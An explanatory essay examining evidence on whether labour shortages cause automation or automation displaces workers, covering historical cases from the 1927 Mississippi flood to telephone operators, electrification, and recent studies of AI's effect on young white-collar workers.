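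Divided labour played a large part in modern AI, though at a different stage from the one Smith's theory suggests. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to the rise of deep learning, relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do very small tasks for pay. Researchers split the labelling of millions of pictures into these tasks because they wanted to train and test machines, so in this case the plan for the machine came before the division of labour.

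## What do economic studies show about cause and effect?

Suppose a machine costs £70,000 a year and does the work of three people. At a wage of £20,000, the three workers cost £60,000, so their employer keeps them. If the wage rises to £25,000, they cost £75,000, and the employer buys the machine. The higher wage caused the automation, and the automation put the three workers out of work.

In this example, the employer switches to the machine once the wage passes about £23,333. The employer would also switch at the old wage of £20,000 if a better design brought the machine's yearly cost below £60,000. The cause would then be the technology, but anyone watching the factory would see a new machine and three people leaving in either case.

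In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) write the rule as W/A > P, where W is the wage, P is the cost of the machine, and A is one worker's output divided by one machine's. Here A is one third, so at the higher wage W/A is £75,000, which is more than P. The rule applies only to tasks that an existing machine can do, so it explains why firms buy machines but not why anyone can build them.

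Scaruffi uses the same reasoning in *Jobs in the Age of the Robot* (2018). He argues that firms had not automated routine office work in India mainly because Indian workers cost less than machines, and he expected rising salaries and cheaper software to change this. He also credits "the standardization of white-collar work" rather than better technology. Wages, machines and the organisation of work can all change in the same few years, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Economists therefore look for events that changed one of them for an unrelated reason.

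### When workers became scarce first

In the 1920s, cotton planters along the lower Mississippi depended on black labourers and sharecroppers, whom they paid little and tried to stop from leaving. Tractors were on sale, but the planters hardly used them. In 1927 the river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many black families ended up in Red Cross camps that local planters controlled, where guards beat people and forced them to work. Many of these families then left the area, some for cities in the North.

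*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses census data from 163 counties to compare flooded and unflooded counties in the same state. Between 1920 and 1930, the black share of the population fell about 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones. By 1930 the flooded farms had done little more than replace the equipment they had lost. By 1940 the value of their equipment and machinery had risen 46% to 81% relative to unflooded counties. The lower figure allows for differences in soil, terrain and location.

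The gap in machinery between flooded counties and others widened over time, which suggests that farmers were responding to a shortage of workers and not just replacing equipment the water had ruined. If they had only been replacing equipment, investment would have jumped straight after the flood, and the gap would have narrowed as equipment elsewhere wore out and was replaced. Farmers in flooded counties also replaced their mules and horses at first, so they were not just taking the chance to modernise. Hornbeck and Naidu then looked at counties near other large southern rivers, which had no comparable flood, and found no similar loss of black population or rise in machinery.

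The results for later decades are less certain because many other things affected southern farming. In the 1930s, for example, the federal New Deal may have encouraged landowners to remove tenants and mechanise. Hornbeck and Naidu adjusted for New Deal spending in each county, but the flood may have influenced that spending, since politicians could reuse the contacts they had made while seeking flood relief.

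The planters' behaviour supports the view that a shortage of cheap labour caused them to mechanise. They asked the Red Cross to send workers back to them, and the value of their land did not jump after the flood, as it might have if buyers had expected mechanised farms to be more profitable. Machinery seems to have been their second choice. The technology had been available for years, but after the flood fewer people would work for low pay.

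The flood is much weaker evidence that firms must reorganise work before they can automate it. After adjusting for geography, average farm size in flooded counties had risen about 20% by 1940 and 62% by 1950, relative to counties that were not flooded. Farms therefore grew alongside the new machinery and kept growing afterwards. Mechanisation also increased in counties where plantations were not important, so it did not require a large estate under one manager.

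### The end of the bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, the bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The government ended the programme partly to raise the wages of American farm workers, excluding almost half a million braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied what happened next in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. States had relied on braceros to very different degrees, so if losing them raised wages, wages should have grown faster in the states that had relied on them most.

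Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on farm wages or on the employment of American workers. They could rule out the wage rise that standard theory predicts when growers cannot change their methods. Growers did change their methods, adopting technology that needed less labour and planting different crops.

The shortage of workers led to automation without raising wages, which can happen under the adoption rule because the price of the machine acts as a ceiling on the wage. In the example, a machine does the work of three people for £70,000, so no employer has a reason to pay those three more than £23,333 each for long. When workers leave, the wage begins to rise, or employers expect it to, so they buy machines. Their demand for labour then falls, and the wage stops rising.

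California's tomato harvester fits this account. Its designers began work long before the bracero programme ended in 1964, but most growers switched to it only afterwards. The loss of the braceros can explain when growers bought the machine, but not why it was first designed.

Shmuel San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023) found that patents also increased sharply after 1964 for the crops that had depended most on braceros, especially for the tasks that took the most labour. A shortage of workers can therefore influence which machines inventors develop next, even if earlier ones already exist.

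The wage result is more open to dispute. Comparing states would miss a wage rise that happened everywhere at once, and the agricultural economist Philip Martin has pointed to large raises that farm workers' unions won in California soon after the programme ended. Failing to detect an effect also does not show that there was none. These objections matter a great deal for immigration policy but less here, because higher wages would only have given growers another reason to mechanise.

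### Ageing and robots

The supply of workers can also change slowly as a population ages. Younger and middle-aged people do most manual factory work, so an ageing country has fewer workers for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data from 60 countries for 1993 to 2014 to test whether such countries install more robots. They measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55.

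This ratio rises by roughly 20 percentage points more in Germany than in the United States. That difference is associated with about three extra robots per thousand industrial workers over the period, which is about half the difference in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across all 60 countries.

Robots could also cause a country's population to age, if young workers left because factories no longer needed them. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used only the part of each country's ageing that they could predict from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Birth rates in the 1950s were not a response to the robots that factories installed in the 1990s. The estimated effect of ageing was slightly larger with this method.

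The details also fit a shortage of factory workers better than general enthusiasm for technology. Ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, but not more computers or manual tools. Ageing increased robot adoption most in industries that relied on younger workers and had tasks robots could do. Countries that aged faster also patented and exported more automation technology, so demographic change influenced invention as well as purchases.

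Sixty countries is a small sample, and one of them, South Korea, both aged the fastest and installed the most robots. The relationship between ageing and robots still appears with methods that reduce the influence of such extreme cases, though it is sometimes weaker. Countries like Germany might also have some lasting trait, such as a strong engineering tradition, that encourages robots regardless of ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared each country with itself in two periods, before and after 2005, and got similar but less precise results. Ana Abeliansky and Klaus Prettner had proposed that slow population growth, rather than ageing, leads to automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, population growth made no difference once they took ageing into account.

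### When the machine came first

In the autumn and winter of 1830, farm workers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had been a main source of paid winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to work out which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were roughly twice as likely there.

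Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether the machines caused riots, because farmers might have bought them in places that were already restless, perhaps because they did not trust their workers. Heavy soils suited wheat, and the early machines worked best on wheat, so farmers in parishes with more heavy soil were likelier to buy one. Those parishes had more machines and more riots. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs, and more where landowners had enclosed common land that the poor had used.

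This method assumes that heavy soil led to riots only through the machines, but wheat-growing areas may have had more winter unemployment and greater dependence on poor relief even without the machines. Toke Aidt and colleagues have also shown that riots spread from village to village, so some parishes may have rioted because their neighbours did.

The threshing machine was also an effect of earlier changes. It spread during the wars with France, when the army and navy had taken many men from the countryside, and it remained after the men came home in the years after 1815. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the workers who rioted had at least partly succeeded, because farmers in the affected counties were slow to bring the machines back after the riots.

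### Robots and American jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied how industrial robots affected employment and wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They could not simply compare places with many robots to places with few, because a struggling American industry might lay people off and buy robots at the same time. The robots would then seem to have caused job losses that had another source.

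Acemoglu and Restrepo instead measured how quickly each industry took up robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They combined this with the number of people in each American area who had worked in that industry before the robots arrived. By this measure, Detroit, with its car factories, was far more exposed to robots than West Palm Beach, Florida. A problem that affected only American car makers would not change the European figures.

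Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with areas with no exposure to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate national effects of about 0.2 percentage points (3.3 jobs lost per robot) and 0.42%. The national figures are smaller because robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere, and less certain because they depend on a model of how local economies trade with each other. The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total effect on employment was modest.

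Areas more exposed to robots were not already following different trends between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. The results also held when the car industry was excluded, and other kinds of machinery and computers did not have the same negative effects. A shock that hit the same industries in Europe and America at once could still bias the estimates. Chinese competition could be such a shock, but controlling for it barely changed them.

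Studies elsewhere have found different effects. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany, where robots reduced manufacturing jobs but new service jobs made up for the loss. In Spain, Michael Koch and colleagues found that firms that adopted robots added jobs, while competitors without robots lost them. Total employment in an area could still fall in that case, because a firm can grow by taking business from its rivals. The German result suggests that robots fairly commonly displace factory workers, but that the effect on total employment depends on the rest of the economy.

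### Telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, telephone callers usually spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced most local operators in over half of the country's network with mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators.

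The main comparison in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephones by 1940. Cities of this size usually switched completely within a few minutes, so the date of automation is unusually clear. After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

Women who entered the labour market after automation were as likely to have a job as those who had entered before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers whom automation had made available.

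The existing operators did worse. Many women changed their surnames when they married and could not be matched by name from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. This let them trace about one operator in six to the next census. They compared these women with neighbours of similar age and family situation, and with operators in cities without dial telephones. Ten years later, operators in the automated cities were less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

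AT&T's companies chose which cities to automate, and they might have chosen growing ones where other jobs were about to appear anyway. But employment, marriage and school attendance had followed similar trends in cities of similar size before automation, which counts against this. A bigger concern is that operators held only about 2% of all young women's jobs, so other employers could absorb the loss more easily than if automation had eliminated a fifth of those jobs. Displacement was also more serious in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

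### Why AT&T took decades

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why it took nearly a century to automate telephone switching. The first mechanical switch dates from around 1890, but AT&T did not begin to adopt it until nearly thirty years later and did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978.

Connecting a call was a narrow and extremely repetitive task. But the company had built nearly everything else around the operators, so it could not replace them without changing the rest. Preparing an exchange for the change usually took two or three years. The company had to get approval from regulators, give subscribers new telephones, and draw up new numbering plans and directories. Subscribers also had to learn to dial, taking over part of the operator's work.

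Market size also mattered. Increasing the number of subscribers from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of possible connections about a hundredfold, from 499,500 to about 50 million. In big cities, a call also often had to pass through several operators. Costs therefore rose with size, which made automation worthwhile in large cities first. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended it for cities with several exchanges but advised smaller places to keep their operators.

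This case supports part of Scaruffi's historical claim. AT&T had to reorganise its network and change its customers' habits before the machine could do its job. But the machine already existed, and the company made these changes in order to use it. The operators' work had been routine for decades, but that alone had not been enough to replace them.

It also qualifies the adoption rule, because the £70,000 in the opening example has to include the cost of changing everything that depends on the three workers. If retraining, new forms and lost business add £10,000 a year, the employer keeps the workers even at a wage of £25,000. Two firms that pay the same wages and can buy the same machine may therefore make different choices.

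### Slow growth as another explanation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav argues that automation is not the main reason for weak demand for labour. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he accepts that machines constantly eliminate particular jobs, but says this is nothing new. In his account, economies after the 1970s no longer grew fast enough to create enough good jobs to replace the lost ones. He says this was because too many countries were producing manufactured goods for the same world market, and services did not replace manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

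His argument depends on the fact that job growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. Suppose a country's output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 4%. Jobs then grow by about 1% a year. If output growth later falls to 1% and growth in output per worker to 2%, jobs shrink by about 1% a year, even though productivity is rising only half as fast as before. Automation has slowed down, but someone who saw only the lost jobs might conclude that it had sped up.

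Scaruffi partly agrees with him, writing that automation was neither the only nor the main cause of job losses in rich countries. He puts more weight on cheap labour abroad after the Cold War, and points out that Japan and Germany had many robots and low unemployment.

One reply is that automation can displace many workers even when productivity grows slowly. At a wage of £25,000, the employer in the opening example saves only £5,000, or less than 7% of the old cost, but three people still lose their jobs. Economists call such machines "so-so" technologies because they are just good enough to replace workers but don't make anyone much richer. If many firms bought them, productivity would hardly rise, and growth could remain slow partly because displaced workers had less to spend. Benanav's arithmetic describes what happened to output and jobs but cannot by itself show what caused the slow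 growth.

The evidence on robots and telephones is compatible with both views. Robots caused measurable losses in the places most exposed to them, but those losses are too small to explain decades of weak demand for labour across rich countries. In the telephone study, displacement was worse during the Depression, as Benanav would expect, because new jobs appeared less readily when demand was weak across the economy.

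### Which stage each study observes

Much of the apparent disagreement about cause and effect arises because the studies examine different stages of automation. Some examine how a shortage of workers leads employers to buy machines, while others examine how the machines then affect workers.

| Case | What changed first | What the study observes next |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi flood | Workers left | Farmers bought more machinery |
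| End of the bracero programme | The government excluded workers | Growers changed machines and crops |
| Ageing countries | Younger workers became scarcer | Firms bought robots and inventors patented more |
| AT&T's exchanges | Inventors built a switch | The company reorganised, then adopted it |
| Threshing machines | Farmers adopted machines | Workers rioted |
| Robots in the United States | Robots improved and spread | Employment and wages fell |
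| Telephone operators | Cities changed to dial | Operators lost work, later entrants found other jobs |

Scaruffi's phrase "an effect, not the cause" is therefore partly right. Scarce or expensive labour often triggers automation, and the evidence from the flood, the bracero programme and ageing supports this across different machines and very different societies. But machines also affected wages, jobs and public order, including in places where nothing else had changed.

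None of these seven cases compares routine work with less routine work, so none directly tests whether dividing work into simple steps makes it easier to automate. David Autor and David Dorn made such a comparison in 2013 and found that American areas where more people did routine work in 1980 later adopted computers faster. This is good evidence that orderly work leads to the adoption of machines, but weaker evidence for Scaruffi's fuller account, because the data show which jobs were routine, not whether an employer had made them so.

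The two studies of robots can also be combined. *Robots and Jobs* attributes Europe's lead in robots largely to its faster ageing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work found that ageing countries export more of the automation technology they develop. If both findings are right, falling birth rates abroad led factories there to replace scarce workers with robots, and the improved robots then spread to American factories that had no shortage of workers. In that case, automation was an effect of labour shortages abroad and also a cause of job losses in the United States.

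## Is AI reshaping workplaces, or following changes already under way?

Economists could study robots and telephone exchanges decades after employers installed them, but AI has been common in offices only since about 2023. The history of electric motors may show what to expect. Factories could buy them for roughly forty years before the motors did much for productivity.

### Electric motors and factory buildings

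In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. A machine's position therefore depended on where it could get power, not on its place in the sequence of work.

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Builders could then leave out the overhead shafts and put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded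 that individual motors saved energy but mattered more because they let factories get more output from the same capital and labour.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared electric power with computers, which had also spread without an obvious rise in productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his explanation for the delay: "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

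Suppose a steam factory costs £100,000 a year to run, and an electric one costs £80,000 a year to run plus £30,000 a year for a new building. An owner who already has a steam factory keeps it. Someone who needs a new building anyway, and would pay about the same for either kind of building, chooses electricity.

David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Industries may also have bought more motors because they were thriving, so this association does not show how much of the acceleration the motors caused.

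The order of events fits poorly with the historical claim. The electric motor came first, and owners then reorganised their factories to get more out of it. People had designed the earlier organisation around steam, which limited the motor's benefits, so even a highly structured workplace can have the wrong structure for the next machine.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) turned this kind of history into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A technology such as AI needs costly changes around it, including new procedures, training and databases, and national accounts measure much of this investment poorly. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making the changes and too high once the investment produces returns. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

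For example, suppose a firm with 100 employees produces £10 million a year, then moves ten of them to redesigning how it works. Output falls to £9 million, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%, although the ten are developing valuable new procedures. Later the ten return to ordinary work, and the firm produces £11 million a year. Measured productivity has now risen 22% from its low point, and anyone who doesn't count the new procedures as part of the firm's capital will attribute too much of that rise to efficiency.

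Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, once they corrected for unmeasured intangible investments tied mostly to software and, to a lesser extent, hardware. They found that the effect of AI was small but growing.

The model can't show that AI will eventually raise productivity, because a useless technology would also cause an initial dip. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 to look for a later rise. Factories that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster over time. Productivity fell most in older factories, and nearly a third of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as regular monitoring of production targets. The practices those factories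 had before AI therefore seem to have been worth keeping. The surveys mostly cover the period before ChatGPT, and the AI in factories was often software for prediction or inspection.

Gains can also arrive without any reorganisation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Their jobs hardly changed, but they resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the improvement began within the first month. However, the company already handled its customers in writing, recorded every chat and measured each worker's results, which made the quick gains possible.

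The advertising company WPP had 55,000 job titles for about 100,000 employees. Grainger (2026), in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*, reports that after its board pressed for higher productivity, the company used AI to help map what staff did each day, and replaced the titles with 600 types of role covering 85% of its workforce. Scaruffi expected this sort of standardisation to come before machines. Pressure to cut costs triggered it, as he would have predicted, but WPP was already using AI to help carry it out. The account comes from Josh Bersin, whose firm advises companies on such changes, and it includes no figures for what WPP gained.

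### What firms build for AI agents

An agent that has to check an order needs access to the company's records. Programmers used to write a separate connection for each combination of AI system and database, so ten AI systems and fifty databases or other tools could require 500 connections. If all the systems and tools follow one standard, 60 are enough, one for each system and each tool.

Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. A company runs a small program, called a server, that lists the actions an agent can take, describes each in ordinary language and specifies what information each one needs. The agent's software reads the list, the model picks an action and fills in the details, and the server carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025. By December of that year, Anthropic counted more than 10,000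 active public servers.

Firms built these connections for AI, but most of what they connect to is older. The order database exists because the company had to track its orders, and other programs could often read it already. Software projects also had instructions for new programmers long before agents existed. Many now add a file called AGENTS.md, with instructions for agents on how to run the tests and which conventions to follow, and much of it would help a new employee too.

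Cleaning records is a larger job. Two entries for the same customer may cause little trouble if an experienced clerk remembers which address is current, but an AI agent may send the parcel to the old one. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, 63% of organisations said they lacked the right data management for AI or were not sure they had it.

AI companies also send their own engineers to customers. Palantir, a data analysis company, was doing this with "forward-deployed" engineers well before ChatGPT, and by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had such teams. The engineers find out how the customer's staff do a job in practice, connect the agent to the records it needs, and write tests based on past cases. Much of their work is removing the organisational difficulty that benchmarks tend to leave out, which structures the workplace for the machine much as the warehouse engineers Autor describes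 did for their carts.

Still, an agent may not need such help. Since late 2024, some models have been able to use software designed for people by looking at the screen, moving a cursor and clicking buttons. A direct connection is usually faster and more reliable, which is a good reason to build one even when the agent doesn't need it.

It is hard to tell from surveys of use how far this adaptation has gone, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user even if nothing else about the office has changed. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite a PwC survey from August 2026 in which 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. They also cite McKinsey's surveys of companies. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In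 the 2026 survey, 14% said it had done so, and two thirds said AI had caused little or no change in total employment.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thailand has a national programme to screen people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, whose answers took up to ten weeks. Google developed a system to read the photographs immediately.

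In a test published in 2019, on about 25,000 pictures of Thai patients' eyes, the system caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. The system gave slightly more false alarms. But the researchers had included only pictures clear enough to grade.

Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched the system in use at eleven Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken properly for the photographs. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 pictures as too poor to read. If those rejections were random, and each patient needed a good picture of each eye, 38% of patients would have had at least one picture rejected. The real share was probably lower, since bad pictures tend to come from the same patients and the same rooms.

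The study's rules required patients whose pictures were rejected to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged people from taking part because they might have to make this trip. Pictures also took a minute or more to upload where the internet was slow, and the queue grew.

The clinics were no less orderly than before, but they were set up for a human specialist, who can often judge an imperfect picture and doesn't need an answer within minutes. The system scored high in the test but had trouble in the clinics because the test used photographs that were already usable, and getting a usable photograph was the clinics' hardest job.

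The system did better in a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same pictures detected 84.8%. The clinics still referred 31.5% of all patients, for reasons that included unreadable pictures and poor eyesight. In 2024 Google licensed the system to partners in Thailand and India who planned six million free screenings over ten years. Thailand's screening programme made the system useful, and its use in clinics then changed what nurses had to do, so automation was both an effect and a cause in this case.

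### Counting missing office jobs

The largest dispute about AI at work concerns a shortfall in white-collar jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups' researchers write that the missing workers were never hired, and caution that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

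Estimates of missing jobs depend heavily on how fast researchers assume employment would otherwise have grown. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier used growth from 2015 to 2019 as his baseline and estimated about three million missing jobs (Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*). The two estimates may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the baseline alone could explain the difference. Starting from 32 million jobs, growth that is 0.7 percentage points faster each year adds about 1.5 million jobs in six and a half years.

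Extending a trend can also mislead when the conditions behind it have ended. In 2022, *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* raised this objection to an earlier count of five million missing jobs. Employment had grown before the pandemic partly because unemployment was falling, and unemployment could not keep falling for ever.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main office sectors was down 1.9% from its peak in November 2022 while their output rose, which makes a simple collapse in demand less likely. Output per worker could have risen because AI made the remaining workers more productive, or because managers had hired too many people in 2021 and found that they didn't need to replace those who left.

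Economists at the bank RBC think it is too early to call this a structural break, because productivity growth has not reached the 3% or more a year that followed the spread of computers and the internet (RBC's *Frozen job ladder*). If the J-curve is right, though, measured productivity would be low early on whether or not AI is working.

### Young workers on the payroll

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Software developers and customer service staff rank high on this measure of AI exposure.

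The study found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

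Employers were hiring fewer of these young people, not dismissing them more often. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using a slightly different sample. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

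| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Education is the hardest of these to interpret. If graduates' prospects got worse for some reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are more accurate. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach. In that case, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

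The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. This difference makes 19% a much less certain estimate of the national effect.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the decline in job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI to rising interest rates. These postings peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed, and the economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

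They also show how a hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. At the end of that year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every older group is the same size, because younger colleagues have aged into it.

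If employers then resume normal hiring of 22-year-olds, the missing year group stays in the band as it turns 23, 24 and 25, so the young group remains a quarter smaller for about four years. A gap that merely persisted until 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of any new cause. But the shortfall widened between 2025 and 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This is better evidence, because employers must still have been hiring too few people to replace those who aged out.

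Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the interest-rate argument by pointing out that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates, since the most sensitive include construction. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what happened to software and consulting firms in 2022.

The pandemic explains some of the decline. The most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The loss erased the earlier gain and left them about 17 points below their 2018 and 2019 level. A correction after too much hiring should have stopped near that level, unless employers overcorrected.

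Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that companies could not have reorganised so fast. Almost half of the decline that the payroll study found among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for companies. The history of electrification supports their view that reorganisation takes a long time. But a manager who expects AI to do a job soon can leave a vacancy unfilled without changing anything else. Expectations about AI could therefore reduce hiring before any machine replaced a worker.

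In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the criticism. When they allow for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. In their August revision, they add that these within-firm estimates vary with the choice of sample. Timing alone can't separate ChatGPT's effect from those of other causes that overlapped with it, though it can rule out ChatGPT as the cause of changes that came before it.

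### Comparing firms

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should help separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, which are the same for both, but the results disagree. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger followed about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They found that from early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that had begun recruiting specialists to introduce AI, relative to other firms. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to government registers. Early-career jobs had declined there too, but firms that adopted chatbots were not driving the decline, according to MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026). The Danish data stop at the end of 2024, when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

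Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and, as with robots, a company trying to cut costs could both buy it and stop hiring. Even a comparison of perfectly matched firms can give the wrong total for jobs lost. If a firm that adopts AI hires ten fewer graduates and a similar firm without AI hires those ten, the comparison shows a gap of twenty, though no jobs have disappeared. If the adopter instead takes customers from its rival and each hires ten fewer, the comparison shows no gap, though twenty jobs have disappeared.

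Government records avoid the limits of data from one payroll company, but they allow comparisons between industries and states instead of firms. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. The speed of the drop is concerning, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI caused it, because the first version of ChatGPT could do so little. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of these trends may have begun earlier, and that Johnston and Makridis found higher employment in exposed sectors through 2024.

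The payroll study also partly tests whether AI follows earlier organisation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations by their reliance on codified knowledge, which has been written down and standardised so that others can learn it from books or procedures. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more. Experienced workers did better where the job depended on skills learned by practice. We would expect this pattern if past efforts to write work down had prepared it for AI, which would make codification a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it could equally reflect a poor job market for graduates.

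## Does dependence on built environments put off superintelligence?

The argument that superintelligence is far off because machines rely on built environments has three premises:

- Machines are capable only where their environment is structured.
- People have to build these environments, and they build them slowly.
- A superintelligent machine would have to work without them.

If these premises are literally true, machines work only in structured environments and a superintelligent machine has to work outside them, so superintelligence is impossible, however fast people build those environments. Scaruffi did not think it impossible. A version closer to his view is that people must prepare each kind of task before a machine can do it well. Superintelligence covers practically every intellectual task, so a lot of preparation remains.

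Even then, slow building puts off superintelligence only if it stays slow. Suppose machines need 10,000 more environments and people build 1,000 in the first year. At that rate, the work takes ten years. If the builders double their output every year, they finish in the fourth year, because 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 add up to 15,000.

### Scaruffi and Floridi on superhuman machines

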